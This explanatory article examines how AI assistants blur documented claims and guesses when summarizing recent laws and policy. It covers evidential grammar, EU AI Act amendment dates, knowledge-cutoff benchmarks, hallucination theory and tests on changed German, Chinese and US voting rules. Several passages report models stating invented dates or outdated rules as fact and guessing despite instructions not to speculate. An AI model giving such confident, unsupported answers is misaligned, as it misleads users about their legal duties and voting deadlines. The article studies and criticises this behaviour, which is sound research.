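# How AI assistants can separate documented claims from guesses when summarizing recent policy events

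## Documented claims and inferred claims

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude what a new law requires, how a court ruled, or what has changed at a government agency. The answers usually mix statements that repeat a published source with statements that the assistant has inferred or guessed from other information on the subject. This matters most for recent events, because the assistant has the least information about them.

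In an invented example, someone asks about a new food-labelling rule, and the assistant replies, "The agency published its final rule on allergen labels in March. The rule took effect in July." The first sentence is based on a notice in the official gazette. The second has no source; the assistant inferred the date because rules like this one often take effect a few months after publication. Both sentences are worded as plain statements of fact, so a reader can't tell which one is a guess. A reader who looks up the March date and finds it correct may, if anything, have more reason to trust the July one.

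The March sentence has *attestation*, meaning that a source states the claim and the reader could check it. The July sentence is an *inference*, a claim that the assistant derives or guesses from other things it knows and that no source at hand states. An inference can still be true, and the rule may well have taken effect in July. *Plausible filler* is a likely-sounding detail that an assistant writes as fact when it lacks the information.

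Inference is acceptable in a summary. A baker who asks about the allergen rule wants to know what it means for a bakery, and the gazette will not have covered that. But when an inference appears unmarked among documented claims, readers can mistake it for one of them. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, describes a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every page links back to its source, but the central causal judgment repeats another scholar's view without testing it against the primary material. Checking the citations would not reveal this problem. Jing's remedy includes requiring that readers be able to distinguish the facts from the inferences.

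### Where an assistant's claims come from

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that computes what is likely to come next in any piece of text. In *training*, developers adjust the model's billions of numerical parameters until its predictions fit a very large body of text. In *post-training*, they adjust it further, using example answers and the model's own graded attempts, so that it responds usefully to questions. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data.

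A model's *parametric memory* is what it can recall from training without looking anything up. The parameters don't reliably link a fact to the page it came from. Even if a remembered date is right and originally came from an excellent source, the reader has nothing to check it against until someone finds that source again.

A claim can also come from a document. *Retrieval* means fetching documents when the user asks a question, often through a web search, and giving them to the model. If a document states the claim, the assistant can cite that document.

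The remaining claims are inferred from either of these. Some inferences are arithmetic, as when a retrieved notice sets a start date sixty days after publication and the assistant works out the day. Others, like the July date, are guesses based on how such things usually go. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) lists "unsupported generation" separately from inference, though in practice a weak inference is hard to distinguish from filler.

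When a model's memory and a document disagree, its answer has to follow one of them. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models some 66,000 false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, and used yes-or-no questions to test whether each model accepted them. The models agreed more often when a statement appealed to authority ("According to the World Factbook ...") than with most other wordings, and less often when it included "might" or "my brother believes". Larger models, and models post-trained to follow instructions, tended to keep to what they had learned. That is right for the capital of France, but if a law changed after the training cutoff, it would produce *staleness*, the statement of a superseded rule as if it were current.

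*Hallucination* is the common name for fluent output that is false or that the available evidence does not support. The July sentence fits this definition because it lacks support, even if it turns out to be true. The alternative is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. The assistant could abstain on only part of the question, by giving the March date and adding that it has no information on when the rule took effect.

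### Languages that mark the source

Some languages require speakers to mark the source of their information grammatically. Linguists call such marking *evidentiality*, and the standard account is by Aikhenvald (2004), who drew examples from more than 500 languages. In Tariana, an Arawak language of northern Brazil, a sentence like "the dog bit the man" needs a suffix to show whether the speaker saw it, heard it, assumed it or learned it from somebody else.

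Turkish has a simpler system, with two past tenses. *Ahmet geldi* and *Ahmet gelmiş* both mean that Ahmet came, but a speaker who saw him arrive would use the first, and one who did not would use the second. English verbs have no such endings, as the translations show. De Haan translates both sentences as "Ahmet came" in *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, but translates the second as "Ahmet must have come" in *Coding of Evidentiality*.

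In de Haan's sample of 418 languages, 237 have grammatical evidentials of some kind. All 237 mark indirect evidence, meaning that the speaker heard or inferred the claim rather than witnessing it. Of these, 71 also mark direct evidence, while the other 166 mark only indirect evidence.

English has many *evidential markers*, words or phrases that show where a claim comes from, such as "they say" or "according to the ministry". But Aikhenvald points out that they are optional and don't form a grammatical system. A sentence without them is still grammatical, which is how the March and July sentences came to look alike.

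The indirect past in most Turkic languages covers both reports and inferences, as Aikhenvald (2023) explains in *Speaking about knowledge*. An assistant writing in Turkish that had read about the March publication and guessed the July date could therefore use *-miş* for both. Tariana has five separate markers for what the speaker saw, perceived by another sense, inferred from visible traces, assumed by reasoning, or heard from others. The March sentence would take the reported marker and the July sentence the assumed one.

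People can also be careful about their sources when evidentials are optional. When Tariana speakers switch to Portuguese, which has no obligatory evidentials, they state their source about once a paragraph in ordinary words such as *eu vi* ("I saw") or *dizem que* ("they say"). Aikhenvald reports that in their communities, people who are vague about their sources can be accused of incompetence or even sorcery.

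### Source and certainty are separate questions

Aikhenvald argues against reading "they say" as a weaker form of "it is so", because evidentiality, the grammatical marking of how a speaker knows something, has no direct connection with truth or reliability, and a speaker can lie by choosing the wrong marker. The doubt that English speakers hear in "they say" is partly a habit of English. The reported form in Estonian also suggests that the speaker will not vouch for the claim, but the one in Shipibo-Konibo, a Panoan language, does not. Shipibo-Konibo speakers use a different marker to express uncertainty about a report.

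In actual use, Turkish speakers' trust in a source affects how they mark information as second-hand. Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 native speakers to supply the last word of sentences that began, for example, "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." or "According to the lady next door, the water ...". After trustworthy sources, people used the direct past 48.5 per cent of the time and the indirect past 23.1 per cent. After doubtful sources, the figures were 36.5 and 33.9 per cent. On the textbook account, the choice of tense should not have differed, because both openings make the news second-hand. Of ten small and mid-sized language models in a similar test, two shifted reliably in the same direction as the speakers and one in the opposite direction. The other seven showed no reliable shift or gave no answers that allowed a comparison.

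A reader of a policy summary needs to know what each claim is based on and how likely it is to be true. The two answers can differ widely, as a recent change to European law shows. In 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act, the main EU law on artificial intelligence, through a measure nicknamed the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline last updated in October 2026, dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May 2026. An assistant that repeated this date would have strong documentation for it, from a named public body on a page that anyone can open.

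The date is wrong. According to a footnote in the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council, made up of the member states' ministers, decided on 29 June. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the 29 June date.

Suppose an assistant's latest information was Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, a news report published between the Parliament's vote and the Council's. The report gave 29 June as the expected date for the Council's formal adoption. If the assistant wrote from this alone that the Council adopted the text on 29 June, it would be making an inference, because the report gave only an expected date. The inference would have been close to certain, since only a formal step remained, and it would have been correct.

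Expressing certainty is different from naming a source. A hedge such as "probably" lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim without identifying its source. "According to the Council" identifies the source and lets the reader decide how far to trust it.

### Why policy invites guessing

A rule moves through stages, and anyone who knows it has reached one stage can easily assume it has reached the next.

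| Stage | What has happened | The guess it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A government or agency has put forward a text | Lawmakers will pass it in this form |
| Adopted | The responsible body has approved the final text | It is already in force |
| In force | The text has legal effect | Everyone must now comply |
| Applicable | Particular duties bind | All the duties bind |
| Amended | A later act has changed the text or its dates | The parts one remembers still stand |
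| Suspended | A court or authority has halted the rule for a time | The rule is gone for good |
| Repealed | A later act has ended the rule | No duties under it survive |

Many people who are not lawyers miss the difference between "in force" and "applicable". EASA's *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?*, a help page from the EU's aviation safety agency, explains that a regulation in force produces legal effects but does not necessarily bind anyone until its date of applicability, when it becomes mandatory. The page also says that an EU regulation usually enters into force on the twentieth day after its publication.

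A model could use that regularity to fill a gap, but for the Digital Omnibus it gives the wrong date. The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, so the usual interval would put its entry into force on 13 August. The amendment's final article instead set the third day after publication, 27 July. The date was earlier because the AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from 2 August, and the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Entry into force on 13 August would have come eleven days after those rules began to apply.

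Different parts of one law can also be at different stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, and eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, began to apply only in December 2026. A summary from November 2026 that said "the AI Act's bans now apply" would have been wrong about the ninth.

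An assistant can cite the official text accurately and still report a superseded date if it relies on the opening paragraph. The amending regulation begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose, and the first gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all of the AI Act's rules will apply. This was the position before the amendment. Much further down, the operative articles move the last of the high-risk rules, those for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

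Plans carry the same risk. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver technical standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the first standard appeared only in October 2026. A model with access only to the original request would have had a firm date and no evidence that the standards would be late.

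How far off a model's guess is depends on when its information stops. If it stops in early 2025, the model has a single date for most of the high-risk rules, 2 August 2026, and no sign that it might change. If it stops at the end of 2025, the model may also have the Commission's proposal for the amendment, published on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It would still have to guess whether lawmakers passed the proposal in time and with what dates. Asked in December 2026 whether the rules for job-application software apply, the first model would probably answer yes, and could quote the law as enacted in 2024 in support, but the rules don't apply for another year.

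## What a model knows about the months before its cutoff

In measurements on real models, accuracy falls over several months rather than all at once at the knowledge cutoff. The fall can begin well before the cutoff date the developer gives.

Models know less about the months just before their cutoff partly because most writing about an event appears after it. In the week after the EU published the Digital Omnibus amendment on 24 July 2026, readers had the regulation itself and some news coverage. Law firms' guides, training courses and passing mentions in articles on other subjects take months or years to accumulate. If a model's training data ended that week, it would have contained the final text in a handful of documents and the old dates throughout two years of writing about the AI Act.

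Some developers acknowledge that a model knows less about the months just before its cutoff. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a "training data cutoff" of July 2025 but a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025, the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive. The current page lists a single date, June 2026, for each of Anthropic's four main models and refers readers elsewhere for the two separate cutoff dates.

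Old text also keeps circulating. The *effective cutoff* is the date after which a model's measured accuracy on dated facts falls sharply. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term with a slightly different meaning. It defines an effective cutoff for each source separately, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. Its hypothetical example is someone who takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that the model's knowledge of the tax code matches the 2022 version.

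"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" estimated how recent the knowledge of various open models was by measuring how well they predicted monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. One of the models, RedPajama, predicted the versions from mid-2019 best, even though its training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions older than 2023, because new crawls of the web pick up old copies and deduplication filters miss copies with small differences. Models trained on a collection that deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times matched March 2020. The match depended on how often a version appeared in the training data, and the newest version is rarely the most common.

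Training also runs in stages, each with its own data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) examined OLMo 2, a model family with public training data. These models were trained first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, more selective one. The researchers counted the verb tenses used with each year in the two collections to estimate which year was the present in each. The estimates were 2020 for the first and 2024 for the second, or 2017 and 2023 with a looser way of counting. A model trained like this could have broad knowledge up to one date and patchier knowledge up to a later one.

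### Measuring the slope with dated questions

For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured models' effective cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They started from about 80,000 news items, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions, and hand-picked those that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The researchers gave the models no web search and told them to write "I don't know" rather than speculate.

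A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters. The researchers then sorted the scores by date and used an algorithm called PELT to find *changepoints*, the dates at which the average score shifts. PELT divides the series into segments so that the scores in each lie close to that segment's average. It adds a penalty for each extra segment, so small random dips don't create new ones.

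| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured changepoints | Refusals after the last changepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
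| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Grok-4, from xAI, comes nearest to having a line. Its average score was about 1.7 until late 2024, and then fell in two steps six weeks apart. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged only 0.72 at its best and dropped to 0.19 ten months before its stated cutoff. All five models gave a cutoff earlier than their developer's, in the case of GPT-OSS-120B by almost three years, so asking a model for its cutoff is a poor way to find out. (Comparing what models can recall with what they claim to know, as *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) does for financial facts, is a separate measurement.)

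Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training data may have ended in early 2023, with a more limited update later. That is possible, but in their full results, eleven models from nine developers have a changepoint on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same fortnight. A common cause seems more likely, such as a change in the mix of questions or in the web data that all of them use.

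The refusal rates matter most for filler. After its last changepoint, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 per cent of the questions. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 per cent, despite the instruction not to speculate. It averaged 0.19 out of 2 over all these questions, so the 68 per cent it attempted can't have averaged more than about 0.28. The smallest Gemma attempted 87 per cent and scored even lower.

A model's willingness to abstain seems to depend more on later training than on what the model knows. Pęzik and colleagues compared an open Mistral model with a version that other developers had trained further. The original refused nearly all questions about 2025 and got all 15 that it attempted wrong. The retrained version refused less often, but only 20 of its 252 answers about events after the cutoff earned full marks, and some of those were lucky guesses or scoring errors.

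Whether a model refuses also depends on whether the question looks recent. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The EU had made that figure its limit in February 2024, some months after the model's last changepoint. Llama answered from older, less protective American thresholds and gave no sign of doubt. Nothing in the question pointed to a recent change, so nothing prompted the model to refuse.

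### Newer models

All five models in the table date from 2025. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models released as late as October 2026. They wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions on economic, policy and market facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. To each model's monthly accuracy they fitted a line that starts flat at a high level, declines at a constant rate, and then stays flat at a low level.

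Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to decline for events in October 2025 and reached its low level for those in June 2026, the cutoff that Anthropic states. On this measure, the model was already losing accuracy on events eight months before its stated cutoff. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, had a much steeper drop, from 37 per cent for January 2025 to 27 per cent for February, where random guessing would score 25. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached its low level in March 2026, in line with Google's main stated date. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol reached theirs in June 2026, later than OpenAI's stated cutoffs of 30 April and 16 February.

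These dates are approximate. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, the low point for Haiku 5.5 mostly fell between March and July 2026. It also varied by subject: March for market movements, June for industries and supply chains, and August for macroeconomics and policy. The August low point may overstate how well the model can summarize a recent law. August comes after the stated cutoff, so some of the correct answers about July may have been good guesses from earlier news. Such guesses are easier with four options to choose from, which an assistant writing a summary doesn't have.

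### What changes when a model knows the date

An obvious remedy is to tell the model today's date. Developers often do this in the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The model could then work out that its information is old.

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured a model's "current year" in two ways, by asking for it and by testing verb tense. For the tense test, they gave the model phrases such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, and checked whether it was more likely to continue with "was" or "were" than with "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely counted as the model's implied present. Across 13 models without post-training, the implied year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. The method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.7 years.

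Putting a date in the system prompt changed the year a model stated far more reliably than the year its verb tenses implied. The researchers further trained a small OLMo 2 model with a system prompt that gave the year, then tested 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the current year, the model gave the target year 94.6 per cent of the time. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the target 1.7 per cent of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Fine-tuning on text in which every year had been shifted moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight attempts. Direct edits to the model's parameters could move the implied year, but they left the stated year unchanged.

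Larger models did somewhat better. Among nine models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did best. Its verb tenses followed the prompt for 53 per cent of the target years, while every other model stayed below 40 per cent. An assistant that correctly gives the date as December 2026 might therefore still write that a rule "will apply from August 2026". This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used short sentence openings and fairly small models, and a full policy question offers many more cues.

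Some recent large models use a date in the prompt. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, which absorbed many local units into others. For one group of these units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old arrangement in at least 89 per cent of answers when the prompt had no date. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, did so in 6 to 70 per cent of answers, and adding a date after the reform lowered that range to 0 to 38 per cent. Many of the models that defaulted to the old arrangement could describe the new one if the question mentioned the reform. A wrong answer about a recent change is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned of it, because the older version may just be the more likely text.

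Including a date in the prompt can also make a model refuse questions it could otherwise answer. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found this in small Llama 3 models when the date was far from their stated cutoff. A prompt also can't reliably hide what a model has learned. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a basic instruction to answer as if its knowledge ended earlier worked on GPT-4o for only 65 per cent of factual questions.

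### How filler arises

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Suppose it has written "The rule took effect on". If the date appeared many times in the training data, it gets most of the probability. If the date is missing, the probability spreads over plausible dates, perhaps 1 January or 1 July. The model still has to continue, so it picks one and produces a sentence like the July one about allergen labels.

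Once a model has begun a sentence about when a rule took effect, it is unlikely to continue with "I don't know", because people who don't know the date seldom begin such a sentence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the problem with a made-up sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a model that composes the whole sentence this way makes a claim about a particular person's lunch that is almost certainly false.

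Telling a model to answer only if it knows doesn't always prevent guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, errors of this kind have a minimum rate. Their result uses a statistical estimate associated with Alan Turing. If each document in a sample states one fact, the share of documents whose fact appears in no other document estimates the chance that the next document will state a fact that isn't in the sample.

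For example, a model might be trained on ten notices that each give the start date of one rule: four for rule A, three for rule B, and one each for rules C, D and E. Three of the ten notices concern rules that appear only once, so there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that the next notice will concern a rule that none of the ten mentions. The model has no way to know that rule's date, and the errors come from unseen facts like this one. The model may well have memorised the dates for C, D and E, which are used only to estimate how many facts are unseen.

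Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With at least 99 per cent probability, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $s$ is the share of them whose question gets an actual answer exactly once. $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 when the answer is a day of the year. $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces the answers it treats as likely and how often those answers occur in the text.

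With ten examples, the third term is far larger than 1, so the formula sets no minimum error rate. With 100 million examples, a once-seen share of 20 per cent and perfect calibration, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 per cent. With one million examples, it falls to about 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a procedure whose error rate is close to $s$, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum from the same assumptions.

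Those assumptions are strict. The facts must be arbitrary, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the others. The training examples must contain no errors and must come from the same unchanging distribution as the questions the model will face. Each fact must have only one wording. Kalai and colleagues argue that dropping the more favorable of these assumptions, such as error-free data, would tend to raise the error rate.

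The result also requires calibration, so it covers only *base models*, those that have not yet had post-training. The usual objective in the first phase of training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could improve its score by rescaling them. Post-training has other objectives. A program that answered from a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make this kind of error, but it would predict text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists after post-training largely because tests reward it.

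More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Under the weaker of two sets of assumptions, the minimum error rate in Kalai and Vempala's original paper shrinks as the training data grow, which left open the possibility that enough data would remove the errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data sets a minimum error rate, however large the training data are. A model could avoid this minimum only by repeating what it had already seen.

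None of these papers measures how the share of facts seen only once in training changes from month to month, so applying their result to events near a cutoff is an inference, though a reasonable one. Kalai and Vempala argue that references to published articles should rarely appear only once, since authors and indexes repeat them, but they make an exception for very recent publications that nobody has cited yet. A court ruling from the last week of the training data has likewise had little time to be cited. Developers could reduce the coverage further when they try to remove duplicates, since ten newspapers' copies of one agency report may become a single document.

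The assumption that the world does not change fits recent policy events worst. A question about last month's ruling does not come from the same distribution as the training text, and the formula gives no figure for that case. Policy facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. A model that has learned the EU's usual twenty-day interval between publication and entry into force will get the date right more often than the birthday example suggests, although this rule fails for the Digital Omnibus.

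## Errors about recently changed laws and voting rules

Amendments to statutes show clearly how a model handles a changed fact. Each amendment takes effect on a known date, and the old wording remains in years of commentary and court decisions. Researchers can also write questions whose correct answers differ between the old and new versions.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses cases under German federal law. In one, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. Ten days later the tenant objects by email on grounds of hardship, and the landlord replies that only a hand-signed letter counts. Until the end of 2024 the landlord would have been right, because section 574b of the Civil Code required written form, which in German law means a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 the section has required only *text form*, a readable statement that names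 its sender, so an email is enough. A model that applies the old version will wrongly treat the objection as invalid.

### How the German questions were made

Prior and colleagues wanted to avoid textbook cases, which models have probably seen many times. They drew sections at random from six statutes on civil, commercial, building, tax and criminal procedure law. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past versions, so they used buzer.de, a private website that records when each version was in force.

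For questions about recent amendments, a program picked a section with a version that took effect after 1 November 2024, and a language model compared it with the previous version. If the change was substantive, affecting for example a deadline, an amount or a duty, the model wrote a reference answer and a short case set after the change. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed all 697 questions produced for the study and kept 312. They rejected questions if the change was only editorial, both versions led to the same result, several questions were bundled together, or the reference answer was legally wrong.

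Of the 312 questions, 115 concern amendments after the cutoff. The other 197 describe events that took place before an amendment, so an older version of the law governs them. Some questions share an amendment, so the set covers fewer than 312 legal changes.

The researchers put the 115 recent questions to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data they assumed ended before November 2024. The models answered from memory, with web search, or with one of two kinds of *date-filtered retrieval*. Both kinds take the date of the events from the question and discard every version of the law that was not in force then. The model then names the statute that applies. One kind fetches the sections whose wording is most similar to the question, and the other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose sections. The model reads the full text of the selected sections before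 it answers.

Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its conclusion, its reasoning, the provisions it relied on and the version it applied. A legal expert independently graded 192 answers, and those grades closely matched the model's. The table shows the share of the 115 answers that earned full marks.

| Model and setting | Conclusion | Reasoning | Version of the law | One-line refusals |
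|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, memory alone | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, date filter and similar wording | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1, date filter and table of contents | 83% | 46% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory alone | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and similar wording | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |
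| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and table of contents | 83% | 50% | 71% | 2 |

### Right conclusions without the right law

Answering from memory, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40 per cent of the time but never earned full marks for its reasoning. This is possible because many of the questions are only about whether the tenant's objection was valid, and random guessing would get about half of those right. The 40 per cent score is therefore no evidence that the model knew the new law.

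GPT-5.1 was right about the outcome in 46 cases but earned full marks for the version of the law in only 16, so it reached at least 30 correct conclusions without a fully correct version. The reviewers had removed questions to which the old law gave the same answer, so a model that applied the old text faithfully should have been wrong every time. Some of those 30 were presumably lucky guesses, or misreadings of the old rule that happened to match the new result. A tenant correctly told that the email was valid would still have trouble if the landlord asked which provision said so.

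The 0 per cent is the share of perfect scores, but the grader also gave some partial credit. GPT-5.1 averaged about 0.2 out of 1 for reasoning and for the version applied, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged about 0.1.

GPT-5.1 refused none of the 115 questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22. The prompt encouraged refusals by telling the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and giving them a sentence to use when the information was insufficient. The memory-only setting provided no legal texts, so following the prompt literally would have meant refusing all 115 questions. Someone who asked Claude about section 574b without that prompt might well have seen fewer than 22 refusals in 115 tries.

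Prior and colleagues infer from the low counts that the models rarely expressed uncertainty. They are probably right, but the counts cover only one-line refusals, so they would exclude an answer that applied the old rule but advised the tenant to check for recent changes. Neither model is current, and the refusal rates in particular may not apply to newer models, because how often a model declines to answer depends so much on post-training.

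### Web search and the date filter

Web search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 far more than GPT-5.1. With search, Claude applied the right version of the law in 56 per cent of its answers, while GPT-5.1 did so in 17 per cent, only slightly more than it did from memory. Each model decided whether to search. One possible explanation is that a model doesn't search when it clearly recalls the old section, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

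Both models did much better with date-filtered retrieval. The two ways of choosing sections gave statistically indistinguishable results, so Prior and colleagues attribute the improvement to the date filter. When they removed the filter for some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially.

The test suited the method, however, because every question contained a date and the system searched a curated collection of statutes with the dates of each version. A real tenant would probably ask, "Can I object by email?" without giving a date. The system would have to assume that the question was about today's law, and somebody would have to keep the collection up to date. Even with the right text available, only about half the answers earned full marks for reasoning, although average scores on all four criteria were between 0.78 and 0.88.

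### When the old rule still governs

A summary can also wrongly apply a new rule to old events. In another of the German cases, a police officer stops a drunk driver on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking the judge on duty, which was unlawful at the time. An amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 allowed the police to order such samples themselves, so a model that applies the current text gets the case wrong.

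Prior and colleagues gave these questions to newer models. On questions that depended on a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right conclusion 35 per cent of the time from memory, 64 per cent with web search and about 80 per cent with date-filtered retrieval. GPT-5.2 did so 50 per cent of the time from memory, 47 per cent with web search and 73 per cent with date-filtered retrieval. With web search, average scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher for cases set after October 2014 than for earlier ones, probably because search engines favor the current text of a law. No other setting showed a significant gap.

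Models can make this mistake even when the prompt explains the change. In *CALRK-Bench*, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) gave models a summary of a Korean judgment and a description of a later change in the law, then asked which of four combinations of offence and trial dates could have produced that judgment. Guessing would score 25 per cent. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 60 per cent when the new rule governed the case and 5 per cent when the old one did. With slightly more reasoning, it scored 75 and 43 per cent. The same increase in reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the old-rule cases from 20 to 72 per cent.

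A model that has missed an amendment tends to apply the old rule to every case, and one that has just read about the amendment may do the same with the new rule. An assistant that summarizes an amendment needs to report which cases the amendment covers and when it took effect.

### Naming the version in force

To attach a date to a legal claim, an assistant has to know which version of the law it is describing. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recall this for Chinese statutes without consulting any documents. The models had to give the date a version took effect, judge whether a version was in force on a given day, and name the version in force on a given day.

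| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the date a version took effect | 79% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| Judge whether a version was in force (yes or no) | 67% | 91% | 64% | 93% |
| Name the version in force | 60% | 59% | 60% | 61% |

Letting the models reason before answering made a large difference on the yes-or-no question but almost none on the other two. This makes sense if reasoning helps a model compare dates it can already recall but doesn't help it produce a version it can't recall.

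When models named the wrong version, they had usually identified the right statute. On average, 85 per cent of the errors were only in the version label, such as "2009 Amendment". GPT-5.4 left the label out in 60 per cent of its errors of this kind. The models had been instructed that a title without a label means the original version, so these answers named a text that had since been amended. Li, Feng and colleagues describe leaving out the label as a conservative strategy, but under those instructions it was a definite answer.

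LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal texts, tended to make the opposite mistake. In 53 per cent of its label errors, it added an amendment when the original law was still in force. The researchers call these labels hallucinated, but the category may include both invented amendments and real ones from a later year. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 omitted fewer labels and added more, and its accuracy barely changed. LegalOne-8B omitted more and added fewer, and its accuracy rose from 25 to 47 per cent.

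### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

The German and Chinese tests used questions written for researchers. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue report, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) instead used questions American voters might ask before the November 2026 elections. In June they put 20 questions about each of ten states to six models with web search, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers.

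Five of the questions for each state contained a false or slanted claim, and the models refuted about 90 per cent of these claims. The other 15 were ordinary questions on topics such as registration, identification and voting by mail, and the researchers wrote full reference answers to them from official sources. A language model flagged possible errors in each reply, and seven analysts then categorized the replies.

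| Replies to ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or otherwise inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

Most of the remaining replies were incomplete. Their main point was right, but a voter who relied on it could still miss a deadline or a required step. In English, about 6 per cent of replies were outdated, and about 6 per cent were inaccurate in other ways.

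Several of the outdated replies could have caused someone to lose their vote. Arizona voters whose mail ballot signatures can't be verified used to have five business days after Election Day to fix the problem, but a temporary law covering 2024 to 2026 gives them five calendar days. Five of the six models gave the older deadline. For the election on 3 November 2026, the correct deadline was Sunday 8 November, two days before the one they gave.

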